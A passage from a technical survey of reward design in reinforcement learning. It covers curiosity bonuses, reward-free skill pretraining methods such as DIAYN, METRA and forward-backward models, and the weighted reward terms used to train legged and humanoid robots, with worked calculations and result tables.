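When a coin's bias is already well known, the error is the same before and after the update, so the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least a constant positive multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. This doesn't prove that a larger gain always gives a larger reward.

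The method was tested on a continuous version of MountainCar with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how many of 100 position-speed regions each method visited, averaged over five seeds.

| What earns the reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
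| Error in copying a random network | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Inverse-dynamics features failed badly, as expected when the agent triggers the noise itself. Noise hurt learning progress the least, but its lead of six regions under noise is small given how much its runs varied. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better than learning progress. MountainCar has only two state variables, so the test is weak evidence of how these rewards would work on a humanoid with hundreds.

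Rewarding familiar observations instead would remove the attraction of static, but it can encourage an agent to do nothing. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested a reward for avoiding surprise in games with discrete actions. The agent learned to catch randomly moving butterflies, which made its surroundings calmer, but in an unchanging maze it learned to stand still. Their agent switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which has more effect on its surroundings. A walking robot rewarded only for familiar observations would probably have the same incentive to stand still.

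### When the bonus outweighs the task

Even in an environment without noise, a bonus that doesn't fade can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a goal is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking there is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the agent can instead stay where it is and collect a curiosity reward of 0.25 at every step, weighted by ω, staying is worth 0.25ω/(1 − 0.99), or 25ω. Staying is therefore better when ω exceeds about 0.024, and improving the search will not bring the agent to the goal.

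*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tested ICM, a curiosity bonus, in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid tasks. In the smallest layout, the agent could find the goal without a bonus, and adding ICM slightly lowered its final score. ICM kept rewarding the agent for turning on the spot. It helped in layouts with three and four rooms, but its advantage had almost disappeared at six. A version that used an estimate of learning progress still solved the six-room task. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* found that ICM and RND could also slow learning when the task reward was already frequent.

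Designers can lower the weight on the curiosity bonus over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the weight as η_t so that it can shrink during training. If it reaches zero, the final stage of training uses only the task reward. But the weight may shrink before the agent has found the goal, and designers rarely know in advance how long that will take. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods still use a fixed, hand-tuned weight.

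In 2022, Eric Chen and colleagues proposed a constraint that automatically adjusts the weight of the curiosity bonus. A policy trained on the combined reward must do at least as well on the task as one trained on the task reward alone. This protects task performance, but it can also remove the bonus too soon, because exploration often lowers the task reward before raising it.

The bonus can also take the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested a bonus close to this form as a variant of EMI:

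r = g(s) − g(s′)

Here g measures how similar a state is to those the agent has already visited. Moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one earns reward, and moving back loses the same amount. As long as g stays fixed, going back and forth or tossing a coin repeatedly earns nothing in total. Like the shaping terms of Jeon and colleagues, the formula leaves out the discount factor, but the part that doesn't cancel as a result is only 0.5% of a direct reward for unfamiliar states. This variant did about as well as ordinary EMI in most environments, including the Atari games, so a bonus may not need to change the task's optimum much to be useful.

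### Curiosity and the cost of movement

Curiosity could also help when the task reward penalizes large actions. Such a penalty can leave the agent stuck doing nothing, even when moving would eventually earn more. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MaxInfoRL* by adding a penalty proportional to the size of the action, K·‖a‖, to the rewards for swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and walking.

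Their method builds on SAC, a standard algorithm that already encourages random actions, and adds a bonus for information gain. An ensemble of models predicts the next state and reward, and the bonus is

I = Σ_j log(1 + σ_j²/σ²)

where σ_j measures how much the models disagree about the jth predicted quantity and σ is the level of random noise. When the models agree, each term is log 1, or zero. The formula names no particular task, but it isn't fully independent of the task because the models also predict the task reward.

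The algorithm adjusts the weight on this bonus during training, much as Roy and colleagues adjusted the weights on their penalties. It raises the weight when the current policy gathers less information than a slowly updated copy of itself, and lowers it when the policy gathers more. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the weight for each task.

Ordinary SAC did poorly with the penalties, especially in the cart and walking tasks. Adding a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight also did poorly, as did the constraint from Chen and colleagues, under which the weight on the bonus quickly fell to zero. Agents that explored first and then switched to the task reward did better, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand. MaxInfoRL did best. The penalty stayed in the reward throughout, so these gains came from better search, not a corrected reward.

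MaxInfoRL also matched or beat the other methods on standard simulated bodies without the added penalties, with five seeds per task. On a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, it did better than SAC at walking and running but learned to stand slightly more slowly, probably because standing requires little exploration. On a different humanoid controlled from camera images, it did substantially better at standing, walking and running than DrQv2, the algorithm it was built on.

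These results don't show how MaxInfoRL compares with the other information-based methods, because the researchers did not test it against VIME or EMI. Later work has not settled the question either. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) tested its method in six continuous and three discrete environments against a newer form of RND and several general-purpose algorithms, but not against VIME, EMI or MaxInfoRL.

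## Tests of training without a task reward

An agent trained on curiosity alone, like those Burda and colleagues tested in 54 environments, seeks out whatever is still unfamiliar. That is little use to a designer who later wants the robot to walk left. Reward-free pretraining is meant to produce a repertoire of behaviours or a model of how the body moves, either of which is easier to reuse.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

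Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method called DIAYN that trains one policy to perform many skills. Each skill is a label z, which the policy receives along with its observation. The algorithm draws z at random at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end. A second network, the discriminator, takes each state s and outputs q(z|s), an estimate of the probability that skill z produced it. The reward is

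r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25 and the reward becomes ln(4q).

| Probability the discriminator gives to the right skill | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (pure chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

The policy learns to visit states that reveal which skill it is using, and the discriminator learns to identify the skill from those states. Eysenbach and colleagues kept p(z), the probability of sampling each skill, fixed and uniform. When they let the algorithm learn p(z), it sampled the most distinctive skills increasingly often, the others got no training, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

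The term −log p(z) adds the same amount to the reward at every step, 1.39 for four skills and 3.9 for 50, so it works like a survival bonus. Eysenbach and colleagues kept it partly because, without it, the reward could never be positive and the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so once its skills are recognisable, it earns more by staying up.

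With no task reward, the hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. The half cheetah learned to run in both directions at various speeds, flip and fall over. The ant learned to jump and walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. The half cheetah is the most convincing case because its episodes don't end when it falls, so a survival bonus cannot explain its running. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) reports that a different diversity objective also produced hopping and walking with the task reward set to zero. This evidence is weaker because episodes for both bodies in that paper normally end when the body falls.

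DIAYN's reward has a maximum, and skills that differ only trivially can nearly reach it. Suppose four skills differ only in the angle at which the robot holds one elbow, and the discriminator identifies each with 99% confidence. Each skill earns 1.376 per step out of a possible 1.386. Running in four different directions cannot earn more than 1.386 per step either, and it earns less at first because all four runs start from the same place. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised the problem and added a bonus for random actions. Randomness makes similar skills harder to distinguish, so they have to differ more to stay recognisable. But too large a bonus makes all the skills hard to distinguish, so its weight is another number the designer has to set.

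To test whether the skills were useful, the skill with the highest task reward on each body was trained further on that reward. It learned faster than a policy that started from scratch, although the comparison leaves out the pretraining steps. A controller was also trained to choose a new skill for the ant every 100 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward of 1 for each. The controller did better than TRPO, SAC and VIME, and better still when the discriminator saw only the ant's centre of mass. That change brings in task knowledge, because it makes the skills differ in position instead of posture.

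### Goals that the agent picks for itself

A repertoire can also consist of states that the agent knows how to reach. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, trained an agent called DISCERN to return to states it had seen before:

1. The algorithm stores past camera images and draws one at random as the goal.
2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and gets no reward until the last one.
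3. A network turns the final image and the goal image into two lists of features and computes their similarity, which is 1 when the features match perfectly.
4. The agent receives that similarity as its reward, or 0 if it is negative.

The network learns to measure similarity by picking the true goal from among decoys drawn from the same store. If the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to each of three decoys, the formula gives the true goal a probability of 89%. Comparing raw pixels would penalise the agent for every difference in the image, including things it cannot move. Features that the agent cannot control don't help the network identify the goal, so training tends to give them little weight.

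The algorithm also relabels some failed episodes so the agent can learn from them. It treats a state from the end of the episode as though it had been the goal and records a reward of 1. As the agent improves, it reaches new states, which enter the store and become harder goals.

Warde-Farley and colleagues report that DISCERN learned to reach a wide variety of goals in Atari games, in the 3D mazes of DeepMind Lab and with simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. Like UNREAL's pixel control, the method needs a fixed list of actions, so a designer must first divide continuous torques into a few settings. A goal image can specify a pose, but a picture of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show whether the robot should keep walking or how fast.

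### Rewarding distance as well as difference

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the trivial poses to DIAYN's objective, which measures whether skills differ and ignores how far apart they are. Their method measures distance by time. The temporal distance between two states is the smallest number of steps the body needs to get from one to the other. A network φ maps each state to a point in a small space, under the constraint that a single step never moves the point by more than 1. A skill z is a direction in that space, and its reward is the progress made in that direction:

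r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the undiscounted total is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. If z has length 1, a skill that bends an elbow in five steps earns at most 5, however long it then holds the pose. A skill that walks for 200 steps to a place that can't be reached in fewer can earn 200. Under DIAYN with four skills, either behavior could earn up to 277 over 200 steps.

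Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated set-ups. The ant and the half cheetah used joint readings, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen used camera images. METRA was the only method that learned to travel in varied directions with the camera-controlled quadruped and humanoid. Episodes did not end early, so a survival incentive cannot explain the movement. DIAYN covered little ground. The curiosity methods mostly produced chaotic movement, even with the ant. Park and colleagues attribute this to the practically endless supply of new joint angles, which lets an agent keep finding new poses without going anywhere.

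METRA can also reach a chosen state without further training by repeatedly selecting the skill that points from φ of the current state to φ of the goal. It had the best results on all five goal-reaching tasks in the comparison.

The formula includes no task, but it favours travel, because crossing open ground brings a body to states that take longer to reach than almost any it can get to on the spot. With a two-dimensional skill space, the ant learned to run in all directions but did not cover every pose of its legs. Versions with a separate label for each skill also produced a backflip and a static posture. The camera tests needed some help from the designers, who coloured the floor so that the images would show where the body was. The main measure of success was the area covered, so the results are little evidence of whether the humanoid moved in a way anyone would want from a robot.

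### A common benchmark

Many of these methods used different learning algorithms and different tests, which made their results hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, therefore put eight of them through the same procedure, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent first practises for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a task from the task reward. There are three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

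- a planar walker that has to stand, walk, run or flip
- a quadruped that has to stand, walk, run or jump
- a Jaco arm that has to reach one of four positions

A score of 100% means the agent performed as well as one trained on the task reward alone for 2 million steps. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. With joint readings as input, an untrained network given the same 100,000 steps did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more with camera images, which the agent also has to learn to interpret.

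Curiosity rewards and rewards for visiting varied states did about equally well in the benchmark. The third family, skill-learning methods such as DIAYN, came last, and none had the best average score on any task. This ranking predates METRA. It may also understate what skills can do, because the benchmark adapted the pretrained network only by continuing to train it. Laskin and colleagues suggest that skill-based agents in particular may need a better way of adapting.

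In 9 of 18 experiments, the score after adaptation stayed level or fell with longer pretraining. Laskin and colleagues consider this possibly the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, since practice without a task reward is supposed to be easier to provide than practice with one.

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, largely solved the benchmark's camera version by changing what the agent carries over. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and then practises the task inside that model. Average scores after the 100,000 steps of adaptation were:

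| Agent | Pretraining | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 18% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent | Yes | Yes | 94% |

With a world model, longer pretraining improved the average score of every family. Rajeswar and colleagues explain that a policy and a return estimate trained on an intrinsic reward are tied to that reward, while a model of the body stays useful for any task. They always kept the world model and discarded the return estimates. They kept the pretrained policy for the walker and the quadruped, whose rewards are frequent, but not for the arm, whose rewards are sparse, because a policy trained to explore could move the arm away from its target. This success depends on the benchmark's design, which keeps the physics the same during pretraining and fine-tuning.

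### From a reward to a behaviour in seconds

Agents in the benchmark still need 100,000 steps of training on each task. Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations in 2021 to remove that stage. The method separates the states a policy visits from the rewards the designer assigns to them. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a policy's discounted visit counts are 70 steps of standing, 25 of walking and 5 of lying down. A reward of 1 for walking then gives a return of 25, and a reward of 1 for lying down gives 5. With these counts, the designer can compute the return for a new reward without running the robot again.

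A humanoid has far too many states for such a list, so the method compresses it into two networks. B turns a state into a short vector. F turns the current state, an action and a task vector z into another vector, and the product of F and B approximates how often the policy for z will visit a given state. During pretraining, a policy learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z) · z as large as possible for many different values of z. When a task arrives, the system scores n stored states with the new reward and takes an average:

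z = (1/n) · Σ r(sᵢ)·B(sᵢ)

The policy then runs with this z, without further training. For a goal pose, z is B of that pose, and for a recorded movement it is the average of B over the recording. In theory, the method gives the best policy for any reward if vector length is unlimited and the data cover every state. With short vectors and incomplete data, training tends to produce only a few policies, which do badly on the tasks people care about.

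*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by adding human motion data. Its model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 69 action values. It trained on 30 million steps of interaction with the simulator, about 278 hours of simulated time, and 8,902 motion-capture clips lasting about 29 hours. The clips record only body positions, with no task labels or torques. A discriminator compares the states the policy visits with those in the clips, and the policy receives extra reward when they are similar. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) says this addition overcame limitations that had kept forward-backward models from being useful for humanoids.

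Meta Motivo therefore learns from more than an environment-independent signal. The clips contain a lot of information about how people want a humanoid to move, and the researchers removed any that involved objects.

The researchers tested the model on 45 reward functions and compared it with TD3, which they trained from scratch on each one. On average, Meta Motivo earned 61% of TD3's return, and a version with a much larger network earned 72%. Scoring the states, computing z and running a ten-second episode took about 12 seconds in total. The smaller version's results varied widely by type of task:

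| Type of task | Number of rewards | Share of TD3's return |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Walking and running | 8 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and similar poses | 6 | 71% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Turning | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues note that the model performs poorly on tasks very different from the motion-capture data, such as movement on the ground. It also has no camera and cannot handle objects.

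### The same approach on a physical humanoid

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a physical Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the model in simulation with 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long, and varied the simulated masses, friction and sensor noise so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulation and the real robot. They also added hand-written penalties for behaviour that could damage the robot, such as driving joints to their limits. Pretraining therefore again included a designed reward, though it concerned safe movement in general.

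A single trained model then ran on the robot without further learning. The robot followed dances and walking styles, moved between target poses and got up after someone pulled it to the ground. It also responded to simple rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height. Adding two of these rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. These were demonstrations on selected tasks, and no success rates were given, so they show that rewards can direct a physical robot in this way but not how reliably.

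In simulation, the version for the robot was 2% worse at following motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at earning rewards than an idealised version with full information and no variation in the physics. Li and colleagues attribute part of the largest drop to sparse rewards. Results also depended on the sample of stored states. For one of the two movement rewards they examined closely, a few runs did very poorly, perhaps because the sample was too small. On the physical robot, different samples scored with the same arm-raising reward produced visibly different behaviours, all of which could satisfy it.

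When the first attempt fails, the system can search for a better z without changing the networks. With a 4-kilogram weight fixed to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. The researchers then searched for a new z, adding a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres up and free of contact. With the new z, the robot balanced for over 15 seconds.

### Whether the reward problem has only moved

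The main objection to pretraining is that it only postpones the problem of specifying a reward. In the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, the agent trains to maximise the full task reward for the last 100,000 steps. Like an auxiliary task, pretraining can speed up learning but cannot correct a badly written reward, so a pretrained CoastRunners boat would still score more by circling in the lagoon than by finishing the race.

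The objection is weaker when the reward is used only to select among behaviours the agent has already learned. Selection involves no further search, so the agent cannot learn a new way to exploit a mistake in the reward. In a forward-backward model, the reward affects z only through its values on the stored states. A loophole that none of those states triggers therefore has no effect on z, although ordinary training might eventually find it. This dependence on stored states also makes rare successes hard to specify. If no stored state earns a sparse reward, z is zero and does not identify a behaviour.

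The results of Laidlaw and colleagues also give the idea some support, since a fixed repertoire keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour, as their penalty does. This helps only if the repertoire is harmless.

Choosing among learned skills with a poorly designed reward can still select a bad one. Eysenbach and colleagues scored their ant's skills with the standard reward, which includes a survival bonus and a control cost. Ants that did nothing received close to 1,000, and no learned skill scored higher. Most of the skills that walked or jumped scored lower. A designer who used this reward to choose a behaviour would probably pick an ant that stayed put, which is a familiar failure of survival bonuses. Watching the skills would reveal the mistake at once, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest letting people choose among skills directly.

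Meta Motivo provides the most direct evidence that pretraining can make up for a poor reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues showed 50 people clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 performing the same 45 reward tasks. The raters judged that the two solved the tasks about equally often, although TD3 earned higher returns. They rated Meta Motivo as more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in only 4%. The researchers conclude that the rewards left much of the desired behaviour unspecified and that the motion data filled the gap.

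Meta Motivo had both a learned repertoire and 29 hours of human movement data, while TD3 had neither, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The preference for Meta Motivo's movements may come entirely from the human data, which designers can also use to train a policy for a single task. The researchers also designed the 45 rewards to bring out particular behaviours, so the comparison tests incomplete rewards better than rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. Giving both systems a reward with an oversized survival bonus would be a harder test of whether selecting from a learned repertoire limits the damage from a bad reward.

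A designer can avoid writing a reward at this stage by giving the model a pose or a recorded movement. *OMG* (2026) addresses how to turn language, audio or human movement into motions that a humanoid can follow. It describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero as operating close to the level of individual movements, so another system has to translate a person's command. A recording of someone walking specifies the gait, speed and arm swing, most of which the Gymnasium humanoid's reward leaves unspecified. But the recording doesn't show which of those details matter, so a robot that has to carry a box or step over a cable still needs some other measure of whether it has succeeded.

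## What rewards are used on physical robots

According to *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), the standard way to train a walking robot is to run thousands of simulated copies at once and then transfer the policy to the real machine. The reward is therefore computed in the simulator, where it can use exact speeds and contact forces.

### Terms and weights

A reward for four-legged robots that Nikita Rudin and colleagues published in 2021 is still a common point of comparison. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists its 15 terms. Only two reward the task itself, which is to follow a commanded speed (weight 1.0) and turning rate (0.5). A third rewards long steps (1.0). The other 12 are penalties, including those for exceeding joint limits (10), vertical body movement (2), collisions (1) and torque (0.00001).

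Recent humanoid rewards also combine task terms with corrections. The table compares two examples from 2026. *ECHO* trains a humanoid to follow motions generated from language, while *OIL* trains one to handle objects and demonstrates the result on a physical Digit V3.

| Purpose | Following motions | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Body position 0.5, rotation 0.5, linear and angular velocity 1.0 each, keypoints 1.0, upper and lower keypoints 0.5 each, joint positions 1.0, joint velocities 0.5 | Hand tracking 0.1 per coordinate, hand near its target 1.0, object tracking 0.2, object near its target 0.2, correct contact 0.2 per hand |
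| Staying up and stepping | Survival 3.0, foot air time 5.0 and 1.0 | None |
| Suppressing unwanted motion | Joint limits 1.0, torque limits 0.01, change of action 0.01, joint velocity 0.0005, joint acceleration 0.00000002 | Collisions 0.5, abrupt actions 0.1, arm power 0.1 |

A term with a tiny weight can still matter, because the quantities being weighted differ so much in size. If the acceleration penalty squares each joint's acceleration, as such penalties usually do, 20 joints each accelerating at 500 radians per second squared would lower the reward by 0.1 per step.

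Some reward terms apply to a single movement. *REACH* (2026), which trains a humanoid to crawl, rewards a head height near 0.5 metres, but only between steps 110 and 149 of a transition. It penalises sideways bending at the waist only when the commanded speed is low. *SSR* (2026), a reward for humanoids crossing difficult ground, weights groups of terms as well as individual terms. The group weights are 1.0 for locomotion, 0.25 for footholds and 0.2 for style.

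### Walking within minutes

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms. Their reward in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* has fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and for every step without a fall. Another term guides the height of the swinging foot. The robot loses reward for extreme joint poses, turned or crossing feet, a tilted torso and abrupt actions. These penalties grow as episodes get longer, so they do little to discourage the first attempts at walking.

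Seo and colleagues used a short reward to train simulated Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids to walk on rough ground despite random pushes. Training took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the policies then controlled the real robots. They don't publish the reward weights in the paper or compare the reward with a longer one. They also tuned the learning algorithms and added mirrored copies of the data, so the short reward may explain only part of the speed.

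Those 15 minutes are computing time, during which thousands of simulated robots practised in parallel. Bohlinger and Peters instead trained each policy on about 14 minutes of experience from a single simulated robot, with the aim of eventually training on the hardware itself. That changes what the reward can contain, because a real robot cannot measure its own speed without external cameras or a carefully calibrated estimator. Their reward uses the onboard accelerometer:

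r = Δt·(10·r_acc + 5·r_hold + r_reg) − 2·[fall]

Here Δt is 0.02 seconds, r_reg contains the penalties for posture, turning and abrupt actions, and the bracket is 1 when the robot falls. The first term compares the smoothed acceleration a with a target g:

r_acc = a·(2g − a) / 0.75²

This is highest when a equals g and zero when the robot stands still. The second term, r_hold, is at most 1 and rewards holding the commanded speed. The robot estimates its speed by adding up its accelerations. With a command of 0.5 metres per second, standing still gives a reward of only exp(−4), or 0.018, so there is little incentive to stand still.

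Both humanoids learned to walk in every run, after about 440 falls each. Without stiffer joint control and mirrored data, only half the runs succeeded within 83 minutes. These experiments varied the training method but not the reward, and they assumed a perfect accelerometer. On a real robot, small measurement errors would accumulate in the speed estimate, so the robot could earn reward for a speed it doesn't have.

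### Energy in place of gait terms

Many hand-written terms describe a gait, for example by setting how long each foot should stay in the air. An energy penalty might replace them, since awkward gaits tend to waste power. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested this on Unitree's four-legged A1 with the reward

r = 20·v* − 20·|v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04·P

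where v* is the target speed, v the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed, ω the turning rate and P the mechanical power of the motors. The first term is a survival bonus, set so that standing still without using power earns exactly zero. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, the robot can earn up to 18 per step. Its trot used about 41 joules per metre in simulation, which costs about 1.6. The energy term is thus small compared with the speed terms and mainly decides between gaits that already meet the target.

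*Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divided power by speed so that one weight would suit both slow and fast movement. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) penalised power directly. The weights in the table are not comparable because the three formulas use different scales.

| Robot and study year | No energy term | Chosen weight | Higher weights |
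|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 2021 | Rapid tapping of the feet | 0.04: walk, trot or bounce, depending on speed | Not tested |
| Go1, 2024 | Bouncing at every speed | 1.0: walk, trot, then a trot with all feet briefly off the ground | 1.5: stops when told to exceed 1.9 m/s |
| Go2, 2026 | Bounding | 0.008: trot at every speed | Less energy, but worse on rough ground |

Liang and colleagues say their method is not very sensitive to the weight, but a weight of 0.5 had little effect and 1.5 stopped the robot at high speeds. Kordos and colleagues found that their robot learned to walk at every weight they tried. They chose 0.008, the strongest penalty that still let it cross rough terrain well.

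None of these studies relied on the energy penalty alone. Fu and colleagues also had to train on uneven ground, since all ten training runs on flat ground produced unnatural, unstable gaits. Liang and colleagues kept penalties for collisions, extreme joint positions, abrupt actions and a tilted body. Kordos and colleagues gave the policy a height map of the ground and set limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes of action and body tilt. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats the episode as having up to a 25% chance of ending there, so the robot loses up to a quarter of its remaining return.

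Kordos and colleagues also trained versions with parts added or removed. Each version had 12 seeds, except the one with limits as penalties, which had three. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance.

| Training signal | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps beyond a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Speed and limits | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
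| Speed, limits and energy | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| The same, with rules for foot timing | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Speed and energy, limits as penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Speed and energy, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The policy trained with the conventional reward unsurprisingly used more energy, since that reward has no term for mechanical power. The version with foot-timing rules is a fairer comparison because it has the same energy penalty, yet it also used more energy and crossed easier terrain. But those rules were constraints, so the result doesn't show that the same preferences would be harmful as reward terms.

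A rough calculation suggests why penalising energy use changes the gait. For a robot with a mass of 15 kilograms, about that of the Go2, moving at 1 metre per second, bounding uses about 174 watts and trotting 41. With a penalty weight of 0.008, this subtracts 1.39 from the reward for bounding and 0.33 from the reward for trotting, when the maximum tracking reward is 1.5. Standing still earns about 0.52, mostly for not turning, so the full penalty would make bounding worse than standing. Kordos and colleagues raised the penalty gradually over 12,000 training rounds, which probably let the robot learn to move before energy mattered much.

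### A style reward from motion clips

Escontrela and colleagues replaced the hand-written style terms with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, adapted to the body of an A1. They used adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation. The discriminator, which works much like Meta Motivo's, receives two successive states and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot. If D is its output, the style reward is

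r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

A discriminator output of 1 gives a style reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. The policy learns to move in ways the discriminator classifies as the dog's, while the discriminator is still being trained to distinguish the two. The full reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the task reward for following commanded speeds. The style reward doesn't prescribe a pose for each moment, as a reward for tracking one recording would, so the robot can move at speeds absent from the clips.

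With the task reward alone, the simulated robot moved by violently vibrating its feet against the ground, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulated physics. These are the simulation results at the lowest and highest commanded speeds:

| Reward | Speed at 0.4 m/s command | Speed at 1.6 m/s command | Cost of transport at 0.4 | Cost of transport at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and motion clips | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
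| Hand-written, with 13 style terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Task alone | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |

The robot vibrated when trained with the task reward alone, but it tracked speed best, with an average error below 0.02 metres per second over the four speeds tested. The error was about 0.06 with either the clips or the hand-written terms. With the clips, the robot used between a fifth and a third less energy than with the hand-written terms. On the real A1, the policy trained with the clips switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

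The designer still has to choose suitable clips and decide how much weight to give style relative to the task. Training episodes also started from poses in the clips, which may have contributed to the result.

Humanoid training now relies heavily on motion data. Bora describes adversarial priors and rewards for tracking reference motions as the basis of humanoid skill learning. *OmniRetarget* (2025) attributes many of the extra reward terms in earlier work to the need to correct faults in the reference motions. With cleaner references that preserve contact with objects and the ground, five reward terms were enough to train policies that transferred to a real humanoid.

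### What a physical robot tests

A policy that does better in simulation can do worse on a real robot. Kordos and colleagues ran two of their policies on a real Go2, one trained with the energy penalty and one without. The policy trained without the penalty had reached harder terrain in simulation, but it failed all five attempts at a physical course with a 10-centimetre platform, a 20-centimetre platform and a downward ramp. The policy trained with the penalty succeeded in four of five attempts. Both completed every trial on flat ground.

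The likely cause was timing, because the bounding policy spent about a quarter of the time with no foot on the ground, which left little room to correct a late step. Adding a 20-millisecond delay in simulation supported this explanation. The delay raised the bounding policy's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, but raised the other policy's only from 0.19 to 0.26. A simulator can therefore reproduce a failure first seen on hardware, once someone knows what to look for.

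A policy also loses any advantage it gets from errors in simulated physics when it runs on a real robot. But researchers seldom test the clearest exploits on hardware, because doing so could destroy the robot. Escontrela and colleagues kept the vibrating policy in simulation, and Fu and colleagues warn that the tapping gait could burn out the motors. There is good reason to expect these policies to fail on real robots, but this has not been measured.

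Exploits that depend on the reward formula can still work on physical robots. A real arm could flip a brick just as the simulated one did, and a real robot can stand still to collect a survival bonus. Successful transfer shows only that the behaviour is physically possible and robust enough to last through the trial.

Successful robots are also poor evidence of how often a kind of reward fails, because they usually follow a series of attempts, and the published report may leave out earlier rewards that produced a fall or an ugly gait. The number of trials is often small, such as five per course for the Go2. Besides the reward, transfer to hardware depends on how much the designers varied friction, mass and delays in training. The 56% energy saving that Kordos and colleagues report over the conventional reward comes from simulation, because they did not run the conventional reward on hardware.

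### Curiosity and auxiliary signals on hardware

Curiosity terms do not appear to be common in these rewards. The rewards used by Seo, Kordos, Bohlinger and their colleagues contain none, and neither do the reward tables in *ECHO* and *OIL*. Two exceptions are the real Sawyer arm that learned from simple sensor rewards and the reward-free model behind BFM-Zero. Other exceptions usually add curiosity to a reward that already describes the task.

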